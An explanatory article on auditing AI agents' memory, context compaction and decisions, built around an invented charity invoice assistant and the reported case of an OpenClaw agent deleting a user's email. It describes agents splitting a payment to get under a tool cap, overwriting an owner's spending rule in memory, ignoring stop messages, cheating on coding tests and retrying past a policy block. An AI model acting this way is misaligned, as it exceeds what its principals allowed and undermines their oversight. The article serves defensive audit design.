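# Designing AI Agents Whose Memory, Continuity and Decisions Can Be Audited Afterwards

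## What has to be reconstructable after an AI agent has acted?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which lets it change things outside the conversation, for example by sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next and work for days or weeks at a time. When an agent pays a bill it shouldn't have, someone has to find out what people had asked of it, what information it had, what it declined or failed to do, and what it changed. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to answer those questions.

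*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, points out that even a correct final answer leaves open which evidence supported it, whether the agent had grounds for its tool calls, and how its memory shaped its decisions. The answers have to come from records that software makes while the agent works, so it helps to know what information each piece of software can record.

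### One task, part by part

Take an invented example. A small charity uses an AI assistant to handle its invoices, and a printer sends a bill for £300.

The bill first reaches the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, and can record both. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harnesses they studied range from about 100 lines of code to around a million. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what this software determines, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when a run may stop. An investigator who knows only which model the charity used therefore knows little about how its agent worked.

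Next the harness fills the context window, the text given to the model at one moment. For the printer's bill, that would be the charity's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the bill itself. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, this text is selected again at each step because space is limited and an agent in a loop keeps generating text that might be relevant later. Whatever the harness leaves out cannot directly affect the next step.

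Small additions to the context window can visibly change a model's answer. In the case study in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a single sentence of stored user memory shifted which sources six models cited. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could not have found the cause. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because the researchers used their own test framework rather than a commercial product, and real memories are longer and messier.

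The model now reads the window and produces text. If the bill looks payable, that text will include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the payment tool) and supplies its arguments (£300 and the printer's account number). Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness receives the request, runs the payment software, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces no more tool calls. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the harness can return an error message in the same way if the tool fails. The model then takes the error into account in what it writes next.

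A request and a payment are separate events in separate programs, so a record of the request does not prove that the payment was made. Sometimes the programs belong to different companies. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the customer's software receives only a report of what ran and what it returned.

A session is one continuous run of this loop. When it ends, the context is lost unless some software has saved it. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, says each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". A long session can also outgrow the context window. The harness may then replace the context with a shorter summary and continue. This step is known as compaction, and it can lose details.

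Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word "session" differently, to mean an append-only log of everything that happened in a run. Software can add entries to this log but not remove them. In Anthropic's earlier design, the log, the harness and the agent's working files shared one container (a sealed-off computing environment), so when the container failed, the log was lost. Engineers also could not easily inspect a stuck container, because it often held users' data. The later design stores the log outside both the harness and the context window, so the harness can trim the window freely without losing the original events.

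Two stores may outlast the session. The memory store holds data that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, such as a note that a particular printer bills monthly. The trace is the step-by-step record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results. The difference matters to an auditor because a trace is useful as evidence only if it stays unchanged, while the memory store exists to let the agent keep working, and the agent may later rewrite it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, groups both under a single component for state and artifacts, which is reasonable for engineering purposes.

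Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it, and note that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Even a full trace that lists a memory item just before a payment shows the order of events but not whether the item justified the payment.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company ultimately wants accountability, which means that someone checking afterwards can tell whether the agent kept to the rules and, if it broke them, who or what was responsible. Auditability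 is the property of the system that makes this possible, because the system has produced, preserved and exposed enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the policy and determining who was responsible. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, which concern the action, its context, the policy, the responsible party and the integrity of the record.

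Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and on their definitions it is hard to see how one could be. But a system can be auditable without being accountable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) takes a more institutional view, in which accountability also requires identifiable people, a body that can question them, and possible consequences. With good engineering, a charity could keep flawless records of its assistant, but it would still fall short of accountability if no trustee had the standing to ask about those records.

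The more common problem is that the records exist but are fragmented. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved the deployment. They write that in many organisations this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Even if each record is accurate, the investigators have no coherent timeline.

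### Complete records that nobody can read

A record is legible if the people who need it can understand it. This is separate from whether the record is complete or true.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a way to measure the separation in one kind of record, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The method scores each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and, independently, on coverage. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning in a language the reader does not know can get full marks for coverage, since an expert could translate it and find all the steps, while easy-to-follow reasoning can score well on legibility even if it explains nothing about the final output.

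Neither score measures whether a statement is true. If the charity's assistant ends each day with the line "I followed the approval rules on every invoice," any trustee can read it, but they need other evidence to know whether it is correct.

Legibility seems to be a separate condition from record fidelity, because a trace of 10,000 steps with every field intact may still be too hard to follow for the person who has to read it. Nian and colleagues would not separate the two. They treat interpretability as largely a matter of fidelity, meaning whether enough fields survive to reconstruct each action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people found basic action traces cumbersome for checking an agent's work. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, so better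 presentation can make readers more confident without making them much more accurate.

Whether an action can be reconstructed also depends on who is reading the records. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) uses the term "institutional legibility" for whether the people who later rely on the traces can still interpret them consistently. A developer who built the system may understand its logs easily this month, but a reviewer next year needs to learn from them whether the action required human approval and whether the software changed between draft and final action. The reviewer may find nothing that links the log entries into a single case.

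### Is ordinary monitoring enough?

Many organisations that run agents already pay for monitoring products such as LangSmith and Datadog. These record which model a program called, what retrieval steps came before, how long the call took and what it cost. *AI Trust OS* (2026) argues that organisations can reuse these data for governance if they have a platform to read and act on them. *Traccia* (2026) goes further and makes tracing the foundation of AI governance, arguing that traces join scattered logs and metrics into a chronological account of what an agent did. Using monitoring data for audits is appealing because the data already exist, nobody has to build a second system, and a chronological account is much of what an investigator wants.

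Many monitoring tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard whose defaults omit details needed to reconstruct what an agent did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what to record about each model call and tool call. In the version current in April 2026, the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. A dashboard built on those defaults could show that a payment tool ran on a certain morning and finished without an error, but not the amount or the payee. The defaults may since have changed, because OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now says the conventions have moved to their own repository.

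OpenTelemetry leaves content capture off by default because the content is often sensitive and bulky, and regulations may restrict who can hold it. Developers can turn capture on, or keep the content in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the trace. But even with every option on, the standard's fields for a tool call don't include who approved it.

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), traces help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks, and they can be technically complete for those purposes while still lacking what an institution needs. A tool history may show that a message was sent, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the action. The paper also warns against keeping everything as the remedy, since rich logs can expose private records to people who do not need to see them.

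Nian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. The log does not show that a policy check blocked an earlier attempt, or that the agent then changed the text, tried again and obtained a person's approval. From the two logged actions, nobody can tell whether the email was sent without being blocked or on a retry that got around the policy. They also conclude that monitoring tools leave responsibility and the integrity of the evidence entirely unaddressed. The support for this broad claim is thin, because their comparison includes only one work on monitoring, AgentOps, a 2024 survey of 17 tools. The OpenTelemetry field list is better evidence for the narrower complaint about approvals.

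Dashboards can make reconstruction harder because they tend to show labels and totals in place of the trace. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited automatic detectors that label agent behaviour on synthetic arithmetic and chemistry tasks, and found that a label could be correct under the detector's rules and still misdescribe the trace. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a dashboard-only approach scored 27.1% on a measure of preventing violations. That result is less direct evidence, since a tool could prevent few violations and still support reconstruction well.

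An organisation can still build audit records on top of a monitoring pipeline, and that is probably the cheapest place to start. It would have to turn on content capture, add fields for approval and authority, and protect the resulting records from later alteration, because an unmodified dashboard does none of these things.

### The invoice case

The charity from the earlier example, still invented, runs its assistant for six weeks. Four days stand out.

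- **Day 1.** The director tells the assistant to ask her before paying more than £2,000.
- **Day 12.** The context has grown long, and the harness compacts it.
- **Day 20.** A supplier writes in an email that invoices up to £5,000 go straight through.
- **Day 39.** The assistant tries to pay £4,800. The payment tool has a cap of £2,500 and rejects the payment. The assistant then makes two payments of £2,400.

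Each of the two payments is under the tool's cap but over the director's limit. She finds them on the bank statement and has four questions.

- What did people ask the assistant to do, and who asked?
- What did it know when it made the payments, in the sense of what text was in its context window?
- What did it refuse to do, and what did other software refuse to do for it?
- What did it change, in the bank account and in its own memory?

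## How does an agent carry work across sessions, and what gets lost?

The charity's director gave her £2,000 rule 38 days before the assistant made the two payments. Software had to carry the rule forward, perhaps many times, for it to be in the context window on day 39. Text can be lost at each transfer.

### Six ways to carry work forward

Harnesses use six main methods, usually several at once.

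| Method | What passes on | What drops out | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed transcript | Earlier messages, word for word | The oldest messages, once they no longer fit | The saved transcript, but not always a note of where the cut fell |
| Compaction summary | A model's account of the work so far | Whatever the model left out | The summary, and the old text if the harness saves it |
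| Notes and handover files | What the agent wrote down, and its working files | Instructions and reasons that it did not write down | Files, with dates if the software adds them |
| Retrieval from a memory store | Items that the agent opens or a search returns | Items that nothing looks up | Read and write operations in the trace |
| Background synthesis (consolidation) | Short items merged from older material | Exact wording, and often the source | The new items, with links back only if the software records them |
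| Standing instructions loaded at the start | The text of rule files | Parts over a size limit, and rules that load only in certain situations | The file, and a record of which version loaded if the harness makes one |

Some losses are hard to notice. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for an open-source personal assistant, describes a limit on how much history the software loads for the model. When the history exceeds that limit, the oldest turns stay on disk but the model doesn't see them, and the software neither summarises them nor notifies the user.

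Retrieval usually leaves a clearer trail than background synthesis. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store appears to the agent as a folder whose files it opens with ordinary file tools. Each read shows up in the event log, so an investigator can tell which stored notes the agent opened. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn that merging memories during background synthesis can discard where a claim came from. They recommend recording which passages each new item draws on and which older items it replaces.

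Whether a standing instruction survives compaction can depend on which file it is in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project-wide rule file before the user types anything and reloads it after compaction. Other rules load only when the agent touches particular files. Those rules enter the message history, which compaction replaces with a summary.

### How compaction loses a rule and keeps the task

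Compaction takes four steps.

1. The harness measures the conversation and finds that it has passed a set length.
2. It asks a model, often the one doing the work, to summarise the conversation.
3. It builds a new context from the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), the summary and sometimes the latest messages.
4. The model carries on from the new context.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction formally. The harness compacts the history H when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of H in tokens (the word fragments that models process), L is the size of the context window and α is a chosen fraction. A compactor C turns H into a shorter text C(H), which replaces H in every later call. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts α at about 0.90 to 0.95 in most harnesses. A rule from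 the conversation reaches later steps only if C(H) restates it or the harness adds it from another source.

The model often leaves the rule out because the summary is meant to let the work continue. An earlier version of Anthropic's default summary prompt called for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Salle and colleagues suggest that a model favours information it needs to continue over rules it needs only to continue correctly. In their own prompt, they explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many.

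Files also make lost task details easier to recover than the rule. If a summary omits a supplier, the assistant can find the name again in old invoices, but the director's sentence may exist nowhere else. Its omission causes no error message, and the next summary starts from a text that already lacks it.

On day 12 the charity's harness might produce this invented summary:

> The task is to check and pay supplier invoices. The suppliers on file are Hartley Print (monthly), Oakes Catering and Northside Van Hire. Eleven invoices have been paid, and a VAT query is open with Oakes. The next step is to check the inbox each morning and pay invoices that match an order.

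Every statement in it is accurate, and the assistant can work from it. But it omits the instruction "ask me before paying more than £2,000", and its last line now reads like general permission to pay. Eight days later, the supplier's email about £5,000 enters the context. By day 39, the context window may hold two figures that look like limits, the supplier's £5,000 and the payment tool's £2,500, and neither came from the director.

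An investigator can use the day 1 transcript and this summary to show that the director gave the rule and that it was missing from the assistant's context when the assistant paid. Without the summary, the investigator can't tell whether the assistant lost the rule or had it and broke it. Compaction is not always to blame. In Salle and colleagues' coding tests, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

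### The deleted inbox

A real case from February 2026 resembles day 12. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to." The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

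The agent then began deleting email in bulk. Screenshots described in Futurism's *Safety Last* show her typing "Stop don't do anything" while the agent kept deleting. She stopped it by running to her computer and killing the processes. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox.

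Yue gave this explanation herself and did not present it as complete. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why her stop messages failed, since she sent them after the deletions had started. An investigator would want to see the compaction summary and a record of which messages reached the model.

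Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction alone could produce such a failure. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and the rule "don't act until I tell you to," in 100 sessions. The agent deleted no email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told the agent to continue, without authorising anything, and the agent deleted email in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Losing the rule was therefore the main cause in this experiment, but the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions when the researchers restated the rule just after compaction.

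### How often do rules survive?

Three studies from 2026 measured the loss, with very different results.

*Lost in Context Compaction* reports the lowest survival rate, with 17% of rules kept on average. The researchers inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into 50 long contexts for each of three kinds of work, mostly at about 100,000 tokens. A model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Most compactors did worse when the rule came early in the conversation, as the charity director's did. Labelling a rule as important helped, but in the tool-use setting no combination of wording and compactor kept more than about 38%. Of 126 rules that people had written in real software issues, the best compactor kept 28.6%.

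Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions in which users steered an agent, and found that 81% survived the next compaction. Summaries lost 6.2% of statements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. In separate long programming tasks with three anti-cheating rules, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two.

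*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests how compaction affects agents' conduct. Seven models each received a rule and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule while it was still fully visible in their context, but after one compaction they did so in 30% of episodes. One of the nine tasks set a $100 limit on purchases, much like the director's rule, and violations in that task rose by 43 percentage points. Three model judges also scored 81 of the compacted episodes. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the episodes where the summary had lost it and in none where the summary had kept it. One model broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and when Chen put the rule back into that summary, violations fell to zero.

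The gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from how the studies were set up. Wang and colleagues inserted rules that had little to do with the surrounding conversation, which was often stitched together from several others, and mostly used open models to do the compacting. The constraints in the coding sessions were part of the work, and over a third of them described the product itself. A spending limit is more like an instruction to leave something alone than a description of a product feature, so a loss rate of about a third per compaction seems a fairer guess for the charity than either headline figure. Chen's 30% also reflects deliberately short summaries. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. All three studies used models that now have successors, which may write better summaries, though Salle and colleagues could not separate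 that explanation from others.

### Getting the rule past the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules outside the summary and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and copies any rule into a separate list. It captured between 90% and 95% of the rules, and agents then followed the rules in at least 93% of test questions. Chen kept the exact text of each rule, which took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions, so restoring the rules had not made them refuse everything.

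If the director raises her limit to £3,000, software that only adds entries to such a list will show the assistant both the old and new limits. Each entry should therefore include its date, its author and whether it is still in force. The charity should also lower the payment tool's cap to £2,000, because agents sometimes break rules they can see. The tool should add up payments to the same supplier so that splitting an invoice doesn't get round the cap.

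*Long-Horizon AI Work*, a proposal on OpenAI's developer forum, would have every session load its material in the same order from readable, versioned files. The proposal includes no evaluation, but if the assistant always loads the system prompt, then the rules, then the latest handover note, an auditor can easily spot a missing file. Shah and Kathrotia add that the harness should log a hash of each file it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's text, and it changes if anyone edits that text.

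**Dated handover notes.** AI Engineer, a conference series, describes the files that Anthropic's pattern for long coding projects uses. They include a feature list, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores a dated history of changes. Some harnesses go further, discarding the old context and starting a new agent from the handover material. This works only if, in Anthropic's description, that material holds enough state for the next agent. For the charity, a note might read:

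> This is the handover note for day 12 at 17:40. The director's rule from day 1 is still in force: "ask me before paying more than £2,000". The VAT query with Oakes is still open. I paid invoices 10 and 11 today. The full conversation is in transcript 12.

The note quotes the director because a paraphrase could change the rule's meaning, and it cites the transcript so that a reader can check the quotation.

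Anthropic's separate session log is one way to keep the original messages from before compaction. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, the institute's testing software and OpenClaw also keep every message. Keeping them matters even more when nobody can read the summary. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable," so an investigator has the old messages and the later behaviour but cannot inspect what was carried over from one to the other.

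The saved text is mainly for investigators. When Salle and colleagues gave agents a file containing the old context, no model's task scores improved, and one model's score on a research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not measure whether the file helped agents follow the rules.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record the list of rules before and after each compaction, along with a pointer to the full transcript and the transcript's hash. Ordinary code can check whether invoice numbers and other exact identifiers survived. A model has to judge whether a paraphrased rule survived, and the log should then include that model's prompt and answer. If a rule is missing, the harness can block the summary or repair it.

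They tested records of this kind on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults such as dropped rules and incomplete rollbacks. The full records were enough to locate the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Removing the before-and-after comparisons from the full records lowered the figure to 83.3%. They designed both the faults and the records, so real failures would probably be harder to locate. The records take little storage (a compaction record averaged 530 bytes), but judging paraphrases adds a model call.

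OpenClaw now does part of this. Its optional quality check examines a summary's structure, pending requests and exact identifiers. If a summary still fails after the allowed corrections, OpenClaw marks it as degraded. It also appends quotes from recent user messages without using a model. Both measures can miss a standing rule from weeks earlier. If the summariser times out during automatic compaction, OpenClaw can continue without a new summary and record the problem in its server logs without showing a notice in the chat.

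### When the model or the system prompt changes

An agent can also lose continuity when every note survives, because the operator may switch to a model that responds differently to the same files. Salle and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three anti-cheating rules per compaction, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as its context window filled. It cites the move to Claude Opus 4.5 as a case where this kind of assumption about a model became outdated.

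How often an agent breaks rules can depend on which model writes its summaries, as well as which model acts on them. Chen paired different summarisers and agents on five tasks. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An auditor couldn't find the cause of that difference in a log that names only the acting model. OpenClaw can switch summarisers when one refuses, and it then records which model wrote the summary.

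System prompts need the same care because they usually pass through compaction unchanged. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rules were in a preserved system message, but rose by 50 points when the same rules were in a user's message. Moving a rule into the system prompt is therefore sensible, but anyone who later edits that prompt can remove the rule without leaving a record in the conversation. The prompt can also change without a deliberate edit, as when attaching one of Anthropic's memory stores automatically adds a description of the store.

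Each such change should have a separate dated entry in the log, giving the old and new versions, the person or process that made the change, and the full text of any altered prompt. The entry should also cover the summariser, the summary prompt, the harness version and any persona file the harness loads. If the charity's software supplier switched models on day 30, an investigator without that entry would compare days 20 and 39 as if the same system had run on both.

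## What should an inspectable memory store show?

An agent's own notes can also change between sessions. Suppose the charity's assistant keeps a file about payment approvals in its memory store. On day 1 it writes the director's £2,000 rule there. On day 20, after the supplier's email, it replaces that line with "Invoices up to £5,000 go straight through." Someone who opens the file on day 42 sees only the new rule, which looks plausible, and can't tell that it replaced an earlier one.

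To find out what happened, the director has to be able to do five things:

- see every item in the store
- see who or what wrote each item, and when
- see what text it replaced
- find out when the agent read it
- correct it, or restore an earlier text, without destroying the evidence of the mistake

Many systems don't keep the text they replace. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as built to move only forward, so an item's earlier state is often lost once the software overwrites or merges it. Anthropic and OpenAI both run memory in commercial products, and their designs differ on nearly every point in the list.

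### Text files with a version for every change

Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents, and its memory feature has been in public beta since April 2026. People can list, read and edit the files in an agent's store through a web console or from their own software, so a reviewer sees the same text the model would read.

Every change to a file adds a memory version, which is a saved copy with a time, an author and a hash of the text. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author: an agent's session, an API key (a credential that other software uses), a human user, or a service account (an identity for an automated program). Deleting a file also adds a version, and the previous version still holds the deleted text.

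When an agent writes a file, the version's author field names the session but not the person or key that started it. Anthropic's *메모리 버전 목록 조회* (Korean for "list memory versions") describes the field as showing "who made the change, not who is ultimately responsible for it." In the charity's case, the day 20 version would point to that day's session, and the investigator would have to open the session's log to find the supplier's email.

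Reading a file doesn't create a new version, so someone has to search the log of every session that had the store attached to find out when the assistant last opened the approvals file. The search has to cover more than the file's name, because a shell command that prints the whole folder would appear in the log as a single tool call.

Anthropic limits each file to 100 kB (about 25,000 tokens), each store to 2,000 files and each session to eight stores. When a store is full, the agent can't create new files but can still edit existing ones. Stores attach with read and write access by default. Anthropic warns that this is risky for agents that handle outside material, because instructions hidden in an email or web page could lead the agent to write something false that later sessions read as trusted memory.

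The alternative is a read-only store. The file system rejects writes to it, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The charity could have kept the director's rules in a read-only store and let the assistant write its working notes in a separate, writable one. The assistant's attempt to change the limit on day 20 would then have failed.

There is no restore command. To roll a file back, someone retrieves the old version and saves its text as a new version. This is clumsy but useful for an audit, because the wrong line stays in the history between the two correct ones. This method handles one file at a time, so to restore the whole store, someone has to work out what every file contained at the chosen moment.

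"Immutable" is Anthropic's word for these versions, and it covers less than it might seem to.

- **Expiry.** As of June 2026, Anthropic kept versions for 30 days. It always kept recent versions, whatever their age, and advised customers to export the history if they needed it for longer. Its newer reference pages mention a retention period without giving its length.
- **Redaction.** A person or program with access can blank a version's text, path, size and hash. The author and date remain, along with a record of who did the blanking. Agents can't redact, and nobody can redact the current version of a live file until a newer one replaces it. Whether redaction satisfies a legal request for erasure is a separate matter.
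- **Deletion of the store.** According to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, deleting a store makes all its files and versions unretrievable. An agent's mistake can't erase the history, but an administrator can.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job for consolidating memory, still a research preview in November 2026. The job reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. It never modifies the old store, and its transcript stays available, so a reviewer can compare the two stores and see what the model read during the job. Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting the old store after switching to the new one. Archiving is much better for an audit, because deleting a store also deletes its versions.

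Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports large gains for some customers. Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost, and Wisedocs says its document checks became 30% faster. These are the customers' own figures. They measure the effect of memory as a whole, so they don't show how much the version history contributes.

### ChatGPT's move from a list to a synthesis

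ChatGPT's memory started out easy to inspect and became harder to inspect as it improved. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the changes. In April 2024, ChatGPT saved memories to a list only during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. Users could read the list, but it missed whatever nobody had flagged, and its entries went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, also called dreaming, that synthesises what seems relevant from many past chats. The rebuilt version of June 2026 made that synthesis the foundation of the whole system.

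OpenAI compared the three generations on its own evaluations and reports that the new system is better at recalling facts about users and applying their preferences. It also reports "a substantial lift" on questions whose right answer changes over time. In its example, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT stops suggesting restaurants in Singapore. Serving the feature to free users also now takes about a fifth of the computing power. OpenAI measured the quality of answers, but not how well users could check what those answers were based on.

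In the Singapore example, the rewritten sentence is more useful to the traveller, but an auditor checking what ChatGPT had on record in June needs the old one.

Users can inspect the synthesised memory in two ways. The memory summary is a page of highlights that they can correct. Sources is a list that may appear under a reply, naming past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, says that both are incomplete. The summary can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response."

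Correcting a memory takes care because the same fact may be stored in several places. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original in place. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If a user turns off the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Some users still have the old list of saved memories, which has a version history on some plans, but the help page mentions none for the synthesised memory.

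| | Managed Agents memory | ChatGPT memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | Readable as text files | Saved memories are listed, but the summary may omit details |
| Author and time | On every version, though sometimes only a session | Sources may link to the chat or file behind a reply |
| Replaced text | Earlier versions, for 30 days or more as of June 2026 | Version history for saved memories on some plans |
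| Reads | In each session's log | Sources, possibly incomplete |
| Correction | Edit the file or write an old version back | Edit, delete, or ask ChatGPT not to mention it |

Comparing ChatGPT with Managed Agents is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Managed Agents is a developer tool and ChatGPT serves hundreds of millions of people who mostly want good answers. But a consumer product can also show memories as separate items. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in July 2026 the Claude app replaced its daily memory summary with individual, categorised entries, which Claude reads and updates during conversations.

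A business that uses ChatGPT may also have two records of the same answer, one in its own retrieval logs and one in Sources. VentureBeat calls this "a competing context log" and advises companies to decide beforehand which record to trust. If the business has a log made by the software that assembled the model's input, it should trust that log, because Sources is not guaranteed to be complete.

### What the store held on day 39

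With a full set of versions, an investigator can rebuild the store as it stood at any past moment. Let τ(v) be the time at which a version v was written. For each item i, let vᵢ(t) be the version with the largest τ(v) that is not later than t. The store at time t is then

S(t) = { vᵢ(t) : vᵢ(t) is not a deletion }.

The store's contents at time t are the latest version of each item as of t, excluding items whose latest version is a deletion. Reconstructing them in Managed Agents takes four steps.

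1. Ask for all versions written at or before t.
2. Group them by the item's permanent ID, since a file's path can change when someone renames it.
3. Keep the newest version in each group and discard the deletions.
4. Fetch the text of those that remain.

The service returns at most 100 versions per request, or 20 if it includes their text, so reading a busy store's history takes many requests. A redacted version keeps its date and author, so an investigator can see that something was removed, but an expired version leaves no entry, and the investigator may not realise anything is missing.

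The rebuilt store answers a question about recorded time, which is when a statement entered the store. When the statement was true is a separate matter, known in database work as valid time. Suppose that the director discovers the two payments and corrects the approvals file on day 43. Its history now looks like this:

| Recorded | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The assistant's session | Ask the director before paying more than £2,000. |
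| Day 20 | The assistant's session | Invoices up to £5,000 go straight through. |
| Day 43 | The director | Ask the director before paying more than £2,000. In force since day 1. |

On day 39 the store listed the limit as £5,000, but the limit in force was still £2,000 because the director had never changed it. A trustee who opens only the current file on day 44 reads "in force since day 1" and may well conclude that the assistant had the right rule and ignored it. The recorded dates point to a different fault, a write on day 20 that recorded a supplier's claim as if it were the director's rule.

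Anthropic's versions carry only the recorded time, so the director has to put the valid time in the text, as she does here. The charity can't rely on the default retention, because by day 43 the first version is 42 days old and is kept only if it still counts as recent. An automatic weekly export would ensure the charity has a copy. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention automatic notices when a store's status changes. These have been available since July and could give the charity early warning of some changes to the store as a whole.

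### Undoing a memory in plain language

Su and colleagues built a system that saves a snapshot of the entire memory after every write, not just the item that changed, so that related records stay consistent after a rollback. If the assistant copied the £5,000 figure into a supplier file and a monthly plan, rolling back the approvals file alone would leave the other two wrong, while restoring a snapshot returns all three to the same moment. The system extends Google's open-source framework for agents and also accepts requests in ordinary words, such as "go back to before the Paris trip".

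It keeps a short description of each change and searches the descriptions in two ways, by matching words and by comparing meaning. It then merges the two rankings. A version v gets the score

Σ 1 / (k₀ + rankₘ(v)),

where the sum runs over the two searches m, rankₘ(v) is the version's position in each list, and k₀ is a constant, usually 60. A version near the top of both lists therefore beats one that only a single search favours. Another model re-sorts the leading candidates, and ordinary code restores the winner.

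The researchers gave an agent a complete conversation history and then asked it, without giving a date or version number, to roll back to an earlier point. On LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, the system chose exactly the right version 20.5% of the time. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's table but 39.4% in its text. Even so, restoring a snapshot worked better than the alternatives. With one small model, answers about the earlier state scored 36.1% on LoCoMo after a snapshot was restored, compared with 28.9% for searching the stored items without a rollback and 2.3% for telling the model to ignore what came later.

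The last comparison is a good reason to change the store itself when a memory is wrong, since telling the agent to disregard the £5,000 line will probably work badly while the line is still there. The low selection scores are a reason to choose the version by number, which the system also allows, or at least to have a person confirm the choice. Real requests would often include a date, which should make the search easier.

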